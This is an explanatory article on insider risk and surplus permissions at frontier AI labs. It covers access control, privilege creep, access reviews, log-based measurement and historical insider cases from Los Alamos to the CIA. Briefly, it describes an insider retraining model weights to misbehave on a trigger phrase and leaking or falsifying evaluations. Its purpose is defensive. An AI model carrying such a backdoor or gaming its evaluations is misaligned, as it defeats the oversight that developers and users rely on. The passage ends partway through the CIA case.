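# Excess access and insider risk inside frontier AI organizations

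## What frontier AI organizations protect, and who counts as an insider

Insider risk is the possibility that a person with authorized access to an organization will harm it, deliberately or not. A frontier AI organization is a company or laboratory, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Its insiders are all the people authorized to use its systems, enter its premises or know its plans, including employees, executives, contractors and partners' staff.

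Excess access is authorized access that a person's current work does not require. For example, a researcher who has changed teams may still be able to open the old team's files. This usually makes no difference, but if the researcher turns against the company, gives in to a threat, makes a bad mistake or loses control of the account, the damage can extend to everything the account can open.

### Four kinds of asset

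*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts harm to information into three categories, and engineers still use much the same ones. Unauthorized release means the wrong person reads something. Unauthorized modification means someone changes it, perhaps without reading it. Denial of use covers acts such as crashing a system. Frontier AI organizations have four kinds of asset that insiders can harm in these ways.

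Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The research organization RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on them because nearly everything that makes a frontier model expensive goes into producing them. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) for models of that time. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, and a transfer that large is somewhat easier to notice or block.

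RAND's study covers only the theft of weights, but an insider can also alter them. Someone with permission to overwrite the weights file could replace it with a version further trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and ordinary users might not notice. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by both internal and external parties, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

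Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that improve models or make them cheaper to train. An insight might be a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a technique for running a trained model faster. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An insight usually exists in several places at once, including code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads.

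An insider can copy the code or the document like any other file, but many insights are small enough to remember. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture underlying most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Withdrawing someone's permission to read a document doesn't remove what they have already learned from it. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, whereas an insight can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this only helps someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

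Evaluations are the tests an organization runs to learn what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone carry out a serious attack. If the questions and answers leak into training data, a model can score well by recalling them, and the test no longer measures its ability. An insider can also falsify results directly by changing a score, discarding the runs that went badly or editing the grading program. Either harm can affect decisions about release, and could lead managers to approve a model they would have held back had the results been accurate. According to Mayer Brown's summary, SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use assessments of risk and of safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

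The remaining kind is sensitive projects, such as an unannounced model, work for a government customer, or an investigation of an unfixed security flaw. Exposure causes the harm, and revealing only that the project exists may be enough. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an intruder can infer content from patterns of use alone, a technique called traffic analysis. An employee who cannot open any of a project's files may still see its name in a company-wide directory, or notice which colleagues have all joined the same private channel.

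### From login to log entry

An account is the record a computer system uses to recognize a user. Programs, scripts and AI agents also have accounts, called machine accounts. A permission is an account's recorded right to do something to a resource, such as read a file or start a job. Administrators are the people who can create accounts and change what they may do. Granting permissions one by one is unworkable in a large company, so administrators mostly grant them in named bundles called roles. When an administrator gives a role to a group, which is a named list of accounts, every account in the group receives every permission in the role, whether or not it will use them all. Logs are the running record of what each account did.

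Suppose a researcher wants to read a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that a training run saves partway through. Companies differ in the details, but a typical sequence looks like this:

1. The researcher signs in through a single page that serves all the company's systems, using a password and a second proof such as a hardware security key. The identity service issues a token, a signed digital ticket that names the account and expires after some hours.
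2. She enters a command to read the checkpoint. Her computer sends the storage service the file's address, the operation ("read") and the token.
3. The storage service verifies the token's signature and expiry time. It may also check that the request comes from a company laptop with current software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security, from the AI developers' industry body, recommends such checks because a place on the company network is not adequate protection by itself.
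4. The service looks up her groups and their roles. Her account belongs to a model-analysis group, and that group has a reader role on the folder. The role includes reading and listing files but excludes changing or deleting them. With no matching entry, the service would refuse.
5. The checkpoint sits in storage in encrypted form, so the service requests the key from a separate key management system, which makes its own check. The data then flows to the researcher's job on a company server or, in a laxer arrangement, to her laptop.
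6. The service writes a log entry with the account, the time, the file, the operation, the machine and the outcome.

None of these steps tests whether she needs the checkpoint today. The service only checks whether her account is on a list, and an entry that an administrator added two years ago still grants access. A standard log entry has no field for her purpose either, so a reviewer would see a routine read by an authorized user. She may not have needed the file. According to RAND, most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, and for many tasks she could send prompts to the running model instead.

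Control also weakens once someone receives the data. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described attempts to keep "strings" on information after its release and judged them rare and incomplete. The same difficulty arises today when a researcher saves a checkpoint in a folder that more people can open, because the new folder's access list usually applies to the copy.

The list on the original folder also omits some people who can reach the file. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara can read file X requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. By this test, an administrator who can add accounts to the model-analysis group can read the checkpoint with one extra step. So can an engineer who can edit a program that already reads it under a machine account.

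### Least privilege and separation of privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles because they thought nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Two of these principles are the basis for most controls on insiders.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." In current usage, a permission should also last only as long as the task. In the 1975 paper, the principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from accident or error, but it also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to examine after a privilege is misused if fewer programs had it. For the researcher above, least privilege would mean read access to one folder for the length of one project, instead of indefinite access to every checkpoint.

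Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. If different people or organizations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973. Their examples are bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. The Frontier Model Forum recommends two modern versions to AI developers. Under two-party authorization, which it treats as a case of "quorum-based access," a critical action runs only if a second authorized person approves it. Separation of duties divides a process among people or teams so that nobody can carry it out alone. The Forum's brief gives no figures on how far any company follows these recommendations.

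Least privilege can greatly reduce a researcher's access. It can do less about an administrator whose job requires broad permissions, so requiring a second key matters more in that case. Both measures take time and patience, as Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated. They wanted protection to be easy enough that people would apply it routinely and correctly, and they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

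They also observed that access errors are easier to catch when a system wrongly refuses a request, because the user complains and somebody fixes the problem. If the system wrongly allows a request, normal work continues and the error can go unnoticed.

### Malicious, coerced, careless and impersonated insiders

Official definitions of an insider are broad. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency includes anyone who "has or had" authorized access or knowledge, so vendors, repair staff and former employees all qualify. Including former employees makes particular sense for algorithmic insights, which people still remember after they leave, even when administrators close every account on time. Britain's National Protective Security Authority stresses in *Changes to Insider Risk Definitions* that people with legitimate access can also cause harm unintentionally.

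A malicious insider intends to do something the organization forbids. Money and grievance are familiar motives, but RAND also describes outside recruiters who hide their identity and choose a story to suit the target. They may tell an employee who thinks AI progress is too fast that the stolen files will help slow it down, or appeal to transparency with one who wants more openness, so the employee can believe they are doing good. Capable states may also train candidates before they apply for a job, so that they are already disloyal when they gain access.

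Coerced insiders act because of threats to themselves or their families. The threat can also come after the person has started cooperating. RAND describes adversaries who persuade someone to take a small improper step, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose them unless they continue.

Carelessness includes both negligence and accidents. CISA's examples include ignoring security updates, losing a storage device and sending a sensitive document to a competitor by mistyping an email address. In AI research, carelessness can be as ordinary as saying too much after a conference talk. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no malicious intent but gives no percentage.

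An impersonated insider may have done nothing wrong. An outsider obtains the person's password, takes over a laptop or steals a token after login, and then uses the account. Outsiders can gain this access through deception, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's latest guide, revised in September 2026, added material on AI used to manipulate or deceive.

Someone who steals an account gets all of its owner's access, because permissions belong to the account. In the earlier checkpoint request, once the storage service has a valid token, every later step depends on the account's groups and roles, which are the same no matter who is using it. The log entry will carry the researcher's name. Checks on the device or for unusual behavior may catch the impostor, but an attacker who controls the researcher's own laptop during her working hours can pass many of them. An industry commentary in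 Security Magazine notes that when legitimate credentials are in use, investigators have great difficulty telling malice, error and a compromised account apart.

An impostor using a researcher's account differs in some ways from a disloyal researcher. The impostor lacks her memory and may have to search for things she could find at once, which can leave unusual traces. Resetting her credentials and ending her sessions can shut the impostor out, but a disloyal researcher would log in again. Both can use the account's surplus permissions.

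### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 according to the attackers a system can likely stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers most professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 adds most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, and an SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND doesn't include insiders in the threat model until SL3, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, so a company could fully meet SL2 without planning for a disloyal employee. The SL3 measures also help against outsiders who pose as insiders. RAND based the levels on the literature and on interviews with about thirty experts, who disagreed more about the higher levels.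 Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic insights, and an organization can reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales.

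## How permissions accumulate beyond need

A researcher who joins an AI lab may start with roughly the permissions the job requires. Over the next few years, administrators add more whenever her work changes, and they rarely take any away. Security engineers call this build-up privilege creep. It doesn't require bad faith, and most of it comes from ordinary office procedure.

Bauer, Cranor and colleagues documented that procedure in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009) by interviewing thirteen people who managed access to files or rooms at two universities and three non-profit organizations. The researchers expected most of their findings to hold in companies too, but thought interviews there would reveal further problems.

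### Where the surplus comes from

In the simplest case, an employee changes teams. Her new manager requests the permissions she needs because she can't start work without them, but nobody has a similar reason to request the removal of her old ones. Her former manager may even want her to keep them for a few weeks to answer questions, without setting an end date. Six of the thirteen people Bauer and colleagues interviewed recalled not being told about staff changes that should have altered someone's access. Bauer and colleagues also cite the Société Générale trader who kept access rights from an earlier compliance job.

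Emergency exceptions linger for a similar reason. Suppose a training run fails at night and an administrator gives the engineer on duty full control of the storage system. The ticket closes when the run restarts, but it didn't include revoking access, so the engineer keeps that control. One network administrator in the study resisted exceptions partly because they were easy to forget. Another interviewee handled this problem for laboratory doors by giving each one a spare code, which he could read out over the phone at night and change the next day.

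Access can also spread through groups that contain other groups. Suppose an administrator lets the group "evaluation team" read a folder of test questions. A year later, the team's coordinator adds the group "summer interns" to "evaluation team" so the interns receive its meeting invitations, and every intern can now read the questions. The coordinator may not know the folder exists, and anyone checking its access list will still see only "evaluation team", which looks reasonable.

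A manager can most quickly request access for a new hire by asking for "the same access as Tom." Tom's account still holds permissions from earlier projects, so the new hire receives those too. She then gains permissions of her own, and the next hire's access may be copied from hers, so a permission can remain after everyone who needed it has left. Standard bundles of permissions can also grow. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes how the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) mistakenly added permission to read stored files to one of its ready-made policies in December 2021. AWS had intended the policy to give access only to information about the files.

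Shared passwords and keys are harder to track, because no list shows who can use them. A team might keep one storage key in a script that eight people run. If one of them changes teams, the administrator has to replace the key for everyone to end her access, which may break jobs that still use the old key. Two administrators in the 2009 study faced the same problem with laboratory door codes and changed them every term. A third, whose department had about 1,500 people, wasn't always sure who should have a new code, so he emailed it to administrative assistants and asked them to pass it on.

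Machine accounts are easy to forget because, unlike employees' accounts, they have no departure that prompts the personnel office to get them closed. An engineer may set one up so that a program can copy checkpoints every night, and the account remains after the project ends. Veza, which sells identity-security tools, reported in December 2025 that machine accounts outnumbered human users by 17 to 1 in the enterprises it analyzed, and that they typically last until someone deliberately removes them. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes an organization that, after an attack through one sales tool, discovered nearly 100 other outside programs connected to its customer database. Many were dormant, unmonitored or still registered to former employees.

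Former employees need no access, but removing it on time depends on someone telling the administrators. One university in the 2009 study had linked its swipe-card system to the registrar's records, so access ended automatically when people left. At another organization, the network administrator complained that nobody told him about departures. When he disabled an account, colleagues sometimes objected because they wanted to give it to the person's replacement. Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier study of 49 insider attacks, in which 59% of the insiders were former employees and 43% still had authorized access at the time of the attack.

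### Why the surplus stays

Permissions accumulate partly because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, users report wrongful refusals but not wrongful grants. An administrator who grants too little access gets the blame when a project stalls, while the harm from granting too much is unlikely in any one case, may come years later and falls on the whole company. Removing an old permission is particularly unrewarding, because it might break something today and nobody will notice if it prevents a theft. Each administrator can therefore have good reasons to grant too much access, even though the combined result is bad for the company.

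Software developers face similar pressures. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) explains that broad permissions help developers move fast early in a project. Later, developers may not know exactly which permissions the application needs, and removing the rest takes time and expertise. Official instructions may not help much. According to *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services*, AWS documentation did not adequately explain which permissions a given request requires, and some published examples granted too much.

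*Access Control In and For the Real World* (Sinclair, 2013) reports on two qualitative studies with 52 participants from four companies in finance, software and health care. Sinclair calls current practice "dysfunctional at best" and blames mistaken assumptions about how organizations work, including that duties change slowly and that managers know which permissions each duty requires. The corporate study relied largely on IT staff, so Sinclair and Smith (2012) included more ordinary users when they studied a hospital for *Access Control Realities As Observed in a Clinical Medical Setting*. A wrongly refused request there could delay treatment, so staff may reasonably think that too much access is the safer mistake.

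Even when access rules block someone's work, the people who set the rules don't always find out. *How users bypass access control*, Bartsch and Sasse's study of 118 people at a multinational company, starts from the observation that access problems often remain invisible to security decision-makers. An employee who borrows a colleague's login can finish the job without filing a complaint. Her actions then appear in the log under the colleague's name, and the administrators still don't know that her account lacks a permission she needs.

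Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, proposed changing the incentives. Employees could escalate, meaning obtain extra access when their work calls for it, and the firm would audit how they used it. Incentives tied to the scheme are meant to align the employee's interest with the firm's. The proposal rests on a game-theoretic model, which works out mathematically how employee and firm would each act in their own interest, so it doesn't establish how real employees would behave. For an AI lab, another difficulty is that an audit can't retrieve a copied file. The prospect of a later penalty is also a weaker deterrent for someone who is about to leave or is acting under threat.

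### How reviews turn into rubber stamps

The usual remedy is an access review, in which managers periodically receive a list of who has access to what and confirm or revoke each entry. Regulators require such reviews in several industries, including finance and health care. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) states that a large organization may ask hundreds of reviewers to judge hundreds of thousands of permissions. If 300 people share 300,000 entries and spend half a minute on each, each reviewer has more than eight hours of work.

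Baumer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who estimated on average that 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organizations were excessive. The paper also cites a real review in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of permissions. The first figure is an informed guess and the second comes from a single case, so the gap between them is only indicative. Still, reviewers who revoke so few permissions are probably approving most of them by default.

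In *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), Jaferian and colleagues drew on interviews to identify several reasons access reviews are difficult, including the number of entries, their technical complexity and the frequency of reviews. A manager may see an entry such as "prj-eval-ro-2" and have no idea what it opens. Confirming it has no immediate consequence, while revoking it might stop someone's work before a deadline, so the reviewer has the same incentive to allow access as the administrator who granted it. Managers also have other work to do. According to Baumer and colleagues, some organizations run quarterly reviews when yearly reviews would be enough, because they fear that some reviews will fail due to low participation.

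Reviews catch some errors. One administrator in the 2009 interviews sent access lists to the responsible managers every month, and two interviewees who regularly received such lists reviewed them once or twice a year. They occasionally found people who shouldn't have had access, and wished they could check more often.

Baumer and colleagues also tested whether changing the review screen would help. They asked 102 students to play the manager of a fictitious marketing department and review its permissions. Some saw "accept" already selected for every entry, others saw "reject," and the rest had no preselected answer. The preselected answers significantly changed how often participants revoked permissions, and the researchers reported time savings and less frustration. But they concluded that improving the overall quality of decisions would require more advanced means. This makes sense, because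 a reviewer can't learn from a preselected answer whether a colleague needs the permission, and more revocations will include more mistaken ones. The students also didn't have to face colleagues whose work they had interrupted. Two of the researchers work for Nexis, which sells access-management software.

### A small model

A simple calculation with illustrative figures helps show how much the quality of a review matters. Suppose a researcher finishes four projects a year and keeps five permissions from each that she no longer needs, which adds 20 stale permissions a year. A yearly review then removes a fixed share, r, of all her stale permissions.

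If S stale permissions remained after the last review, the next one starts with S + 20 and leaves (1 − r)(S + 20). The stock levels off when each review removes exactly as many permissions as went stale during the year. This happens at:

S = 20 × (1 − r) / r

If each review removes 20% of stale permissions, S approaches 80. At that level, the total rises to 100 each year and the review brings it back to 80. Starting from zero, 16 stale permissions remain after the first review, about 54 after the fifth and 71 after the tenth, so the number is still growing after a decade of regular reviews. If each review removes 80%, S approaches 5.

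The figures from Baumer and colleagues suggest an even lower removal rate. If the 22.8% and the 1.2% applied to the same organization, and every revocation were correct, reviewers would be removing about 5% of the surplus. The number of stale permissions would then reach about 150 after ten years and eventually level off near 360.

More frequent reviews help if they remain equally careful. Reviewers who remove 20% every quarter, rather than every year, bring the stock down to 20 instead of 80. But they probably would not stay as careful if asked to review four times as often.

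Automatic expiry works better in this model. If every permission ends after 30 days unless its holder renews it, and people renew only what they need, no permission can stay stale for more than 30 days. The average number of stale permissions is then at most 20 × 30/365, or about 1.6. Expiry also makes the person who needs a permission responsible for keeping it, and she is the most likely to notice when it disappears. Just-in-time access relies on the same idea.

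Expiry dates on permissions also have drawbacks. A researcher who regularly uses 50 permissions would face about 600 renewals a year if each expired monthly, unless the system grouped them, and people who renew everything out of habit will keep permissions they don't need. An administrator in the 2009 study set an end date for temporary staff when he created their access. He thought this worked well, though managers sometimes forgot to tell him that plans had changed, and someone lost access too early.

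The model counts all permissions equally, but one stale permission to overwrite model weights could matter more than 79 stale permissions to read old meeting notes.

### Measuring surplus from logs

Counting surplus permissions requires a way to tell which permissions are needed, and researchers often use logs for this. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) defines the problem as a balance between over-privilege and under-privilege, and uses 5.2 million AWS log entries to compare three ways of generating access rules automatically. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) applies the approach to rules that can take more circumstances into account.

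Their method divides a log into two consecutive periods. An algorithm derives access rules from the first, and the researchers then compare those rules with what people tried to do in the second. Over-privilege is a permission that the rules grant but the person does not use. Under-privilege is a permission that the rules refuse but the person tries to use. Sanders and Yue report two rates:

- The true positive rate is the share of the permissions people tried to use that the rules granted. A low rate means a lot of under-privilege.
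- The false positive rate is the share of the permissions people did not try to use that the rules granted anyway. A high rate means a lot of over-privilege.

Suppose a system has 100 possible permissions and an engineer uses 10 of them in the second period. The rules grant her 30, including 9 of those 10, so the true positive rate is 90%. The other 21 are among the 90 she doesn't use, so the false positive rate is about 23%. But those 21 are also most of the 30 permissions she holds, so a company selling access tools could accurately report that 70% of her permissions were surplus.

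For the 2019 paper, a software company supplied 16 months of logs, containing 4.7 million events from 38 people. They used 77 AWS services under rules that allowed everyone to do everything. Active users performed an average of about 66 kinds of action in the first month and about 168 over the full 16 months. The comparison is rough because different people were active at different times, but it suggests that a month of logs misses much of what someone eventually does. An administrator who removed every permission that went unused for a month would probably cause many requests to be denied later.

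Better rules for granting permissions reduce this problem. The simpler role-based method granted each person the permissions they had used before. The newer method looked for patterns that also included attributes such as the user's location, the type of resource and the software making the request. With 30 days of logs, it correctly granted more permissions than the role-based method did with 120 days. It also refused more unneeded permissions than the role-based method did with only three days of logs, when the role-based method granted little because it had few past actions to draw on.

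Sanders and Yue left programs out of their experiments because programs behaved so consistently that accurate rules were easy to derive from the logs. Machine accounts, which often hold the most neglected permissions, may therefore be a good place to start trimming access. D'Antoni and colleagues tested a tool that narrows existing AWS policies to fit past use. In the best cases, the new policies allowed 99% fewer actions but still allowed every request in a part of the log held back for testing. Most of the researchers worked for AWS, which sells related services.

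Whether someone uses a permission is an imperfect guide to whether they need it. Someone who browses files out of curiosity leaves the same record as someone doing her job, and a permission for disaster recovery may sit unused for years before it becomes essential. Figures based on access logs are best treated as estimates, and someone who knows the work should check them.

### Recent measurements

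Most recent figures come from companies that sell tools for finding or removing surplus access. These companies benefit from alarming results, and the organizations they examine are not a random sample. What they count also varies.

Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* reports that 92% of cloud accounts with access to sensitive permissions did not use them over 90 days. Machine accounts made up 87% of that group. The title misstates the result, which is a share of accounts, not permissions. An account that leaves a sensitive permission unused may still use many ordinary ones every day. Sonrai also reports that customers who lock unused sensitive permissions receive an average of six requests per 90 days to restore access. If that is typical, most of the unused access had little value to the people who held it.

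Palo Alto Networks analyzed more than 680,000 cloud identities and found excessive permissions in 99% of them. This figure is close to useless as a measure of how much excess access there is, because an identity with one unnecessary permission counts the same as an identity with a thousand.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analyzed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers in business applications and found that the workers used 4% of them in 90 days. Much of the gap came from people who never used an application. Among active users, the figure was 17%. The method also understates one kind of surplus, because a worker who may read 1,000 documents and opens only one counts as having used the permission fully. When the report counted sensitive records instead, it found that workers had touched 9% of those they could reach.

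Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 open-source AWS applications and compared the permissions developers had granted with those the code appeared to need. They found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications, with a median of nine permissions granted and one needed. In one task-management application, each of five functions needed one permission but had six, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them.

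Much of the excess comes from two shortcuts. In 88.6% of the applications, developers wrote one policy for all functions. In 23.3%, they used wildcards, symbols that grant a whole set of actions at once. For AWS's main file-storage service, a wildcard grants all 106 actions. The researchers studied public code, so companies' private systems may differ. Reading code can also miss permissions that a program needs only when it runs.

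### Why research organizations are prone to creep

None of these studies measured a frontier AI lab, but the way such labs tend to work creates more opportunities for several of the mechanisms to occur.

Research projects can start informally and end without anyone declaring them finished. A researcher may help with three at once, and an abandoned idea may come back when a new model makes it practical. Her access needs are also hard to predict. The first results of an experiment may lead her to a checkpoint or dataset that nobody would have listed at the start, so if her permissions are narrow, she will often be denied access.

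Shared clusters, large groups of computers on which several teams run experiments, can widen access further. Jobs often read from common storage, and a team may run them under one machine account to avoid setting up permissions for each person. If five teams share an account, it needs every permission that any of the five needs. Anyone who can submit a job under that account can then use all of those permissions.

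Fast hiring makes it more tempting to copy an existing employee's access for a new hire, and it makes access reviews less informed. If a lab doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees will have worked there for less than a year. Some managers will have to decide whether permissions granted before they joined are still needed.

Many software organizations let engineers read most of the company's code. This helps people find errors and reuse each other's work, but at an AI lab the code may contain algorithmic insights as well as passwords that someone left in a file. Deleting a password from the current version usually doesn't remove it from the repository's history, where anyone with read access may still find it.

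Checking individual accounts for unusual permissions won't reveal access that every employee receives, such as the access that comes with a shared cluster or an open code repository. A lab could revoke every leftover project permission, and its newest employee could still read most of its training code.

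## Insider cases at national laboratories and in intelligence work

Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have long had the problem that AI labs have now. Their researchers work best when they can talk freely and look things up, but they can also take whatever they can look up. Courts, legislatures and internal task forces have described some of the resulting insider cases in unusual detail. The cases vary widely in how much of the insider's access exceeded what the job required, and so in how much tighter access limits would have helped.

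### Wartime Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. He wrote in his 1962 memoir that each person should know everything they needed to do their job and nothing else. The project was applying least privilege to knowledge about thirty years before Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle for computers. At the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, most of the operators didn't know what they were making.

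J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. He persuaded Groves to relax the compartmentalization rule inside the fence, because problems in explosives, metallurgy and neutron physics affected one another and a theorist couldn't always tell in advance which colleague had the information he needed. Scientists with the right badge could discuss the whole project and attend a regular colloquium on its progress. In return, they accepted an isolated site, censored mail and restricted travel. The arrangement probably helped in the summer of 1944, when the planned plutonium gun proved unworkable and Oppenheimer quickly reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core.

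Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and British citizen, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with a British team and worked on the theory of implosion. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions. Theodore Hall, who had joined the laboratory at eighteen, worked on implosion experiments. He approached Soviet agents while on leave in New York in October 1944 and told them about the laboratory and the implosion method. Neither knew the other was spying. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

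Both men needed most of the access they had. The colloquium probably let them report more, but Fuchs would have known how implosion worked even under Groves's strictest rules, because he was doing calculations for it. The failures were in vetting and perimeter security. British officials cleared Fuchs despite reports of communist ties, and the Americans accepted their assurance. Fuchs could still leave the site to meet his courier in nearby Santa Fe.

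American codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Hall by deciphering wartime Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government never charged him, in part because using the telegrams in court would have revealed that it could read them. The public learned of his role only in the 1990s.

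### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American engineer, worked from 1980 to 1998 in the Los Alamos division that designs thermonuclear weapons. The indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee* (1999), explains how the laboratory divided its computers into partitions. The secure partition required a high-level clearance, while the open one required none. Staff sometimes had good reason to run unclassified data on a secure machine and move the results back. The user who marked the file as unclassified and transferred it was also responsible for verifying that it contained nothing secret.

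According to the indictment, Lee collected classified files in 1993 and 1994, marked them unclassified, moved them to the open partition and usually deleted the relabeled copies from the secure side. The files included programs that simulate the stages of a nuclear weapon and input files with exact dimensions. He then copied the data to portable tapes. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* gives the total as 806 megabytes on ten tapes, roughly 400,000 pages, copied in nearly 40 hours spread over more than 70 days. Investigators recovered three of the tapes.

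One file storage system served both the classified and unclassified partitions until 1995. A laboratory spokesman said in Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000) that the classified and unclassified networks had always been physically separate. Both accounts can be true, but separating networks gives little protection if a user can pass files between them through shared storage.

Lee needed some of these programs for his work, but he did not need the power to decide alone that a weapons program could leave the secure system. Everyone with his clearance had that power. An obvious remedy would have been to require a second person to approve each transfer, though a tired approver could have approved files without checking them, as managers do in access reviews.

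The FBI found the downloads while investigating a separate suspicion, that China had obtained details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. Lee became the main suspect, but the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the bureau never found evidence that he was involved and discovered the downloads only after the Energy Department had dismissed him in March 1999. A review for the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the FBI could and should have learned of them in 1996, or even in 1994. In 1997, less than a month after Lee had copied classified data, FBI agents discussed whether he was sophisticated enough to copy data from a mainframe to a disk.

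In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, many of which carried a possible life sentence. He spent 278 days in jail before trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping a tape, and the government dropped the other 58. Government officials said in a *Statement for the Record* that recent rulings had made it hard to prove the case without revealing nuclear secrets in open court. The judge, James Parker, apologized to Lee for the conditions of his detention and said the executive branch had led him astray. But the court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) also records his view that Lee had committed a serious crime and that 278 days was not an unjust punishment. He observed that nobody had really disputed that Lee copied the files, and that the dispute was over why he did it. Attorney General Janet Reno defended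 the government's decisions at her *Weekly News Briefing* (2000) the next day.

Lee says he wanted backup copies. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, write that he said he took the data home to make consulting easier after he left the laboratory. The files' status is also disputed, because many carried a lesser handling label when he copied them and officials classified them as secret only later.

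The dispute over ethnic profiling was never settled either. Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled Lee out because he was ethnically Chinese. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department intelligence chief who had pressed the espionage theory, denied it. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) calls the claim unfounded and says Lee's own conduct had raised reasonable suspicion. It also raises the question of whether the government used harsh detention to force a confession. Parker had ordered prosecutors to produce documents on the profiling claim, including an Energy Department task force report on racial profiling, but the plea agreement ended the case before the court could rule.

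### The Rudman report

While the Wen Ho Lee case was in the news, President Clinton asked a panel of his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, to examine security at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999) draws on interviews with more than 100 witnesses and quotes a 1986 inspection report warning that any authorized user could declassify a file without detection and move it from the secure partition to the open one. Lee began doing so about seven years later. The panel also noted that Lee had signed waivers in 1995 that let officials monitor his work computers, and that the FBI had only recently learned of them.

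Security clearances at the Department of Energy's national laboratories also showed privilege creep. One laboratory had given high-level clearances to more than 2,000 employees who didn't need classified information. Some people had clearances only to shorten the walk from their cars to their offices. Clearances also stayed valid on paper years after they should have ended. Nobody had clear responsibility for fixing these problems, and at one point Sandia alone answered to nine security organizations within the department.

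The panel put much of the blame on a culture of arrogance and cynicism among scientists and officials, and thought the department could not reform itself. Congress soon created a semi-autonomous agency to run the weapons laboratories, one of two options the panel had proposed. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared at Los Alamos and later turned up. Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000) reported Rudman's view that the department had done little to carry out his recommendations.

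The report is better evidence of weak controls than of losses. The panel said the damage to national security was unknown and perhaps unknowable, and Bunn and Sagan caution that the report may be more negative than the facts justify. The panel's case against the department's culture and structure is also loosely reasoned. The panel called the previous twenty years "a controlled experiment of a sort" because NASA and the Pentagon's research agency had combined good science with respectable security, but those agencies do different work and may attract different spies.

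### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's tools for breaking into computers. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history and concludes that an employee stole the material in spring 2016. It estimates the amount stolen at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the CIA did not monitor users' activity on the network where developers built the tools.

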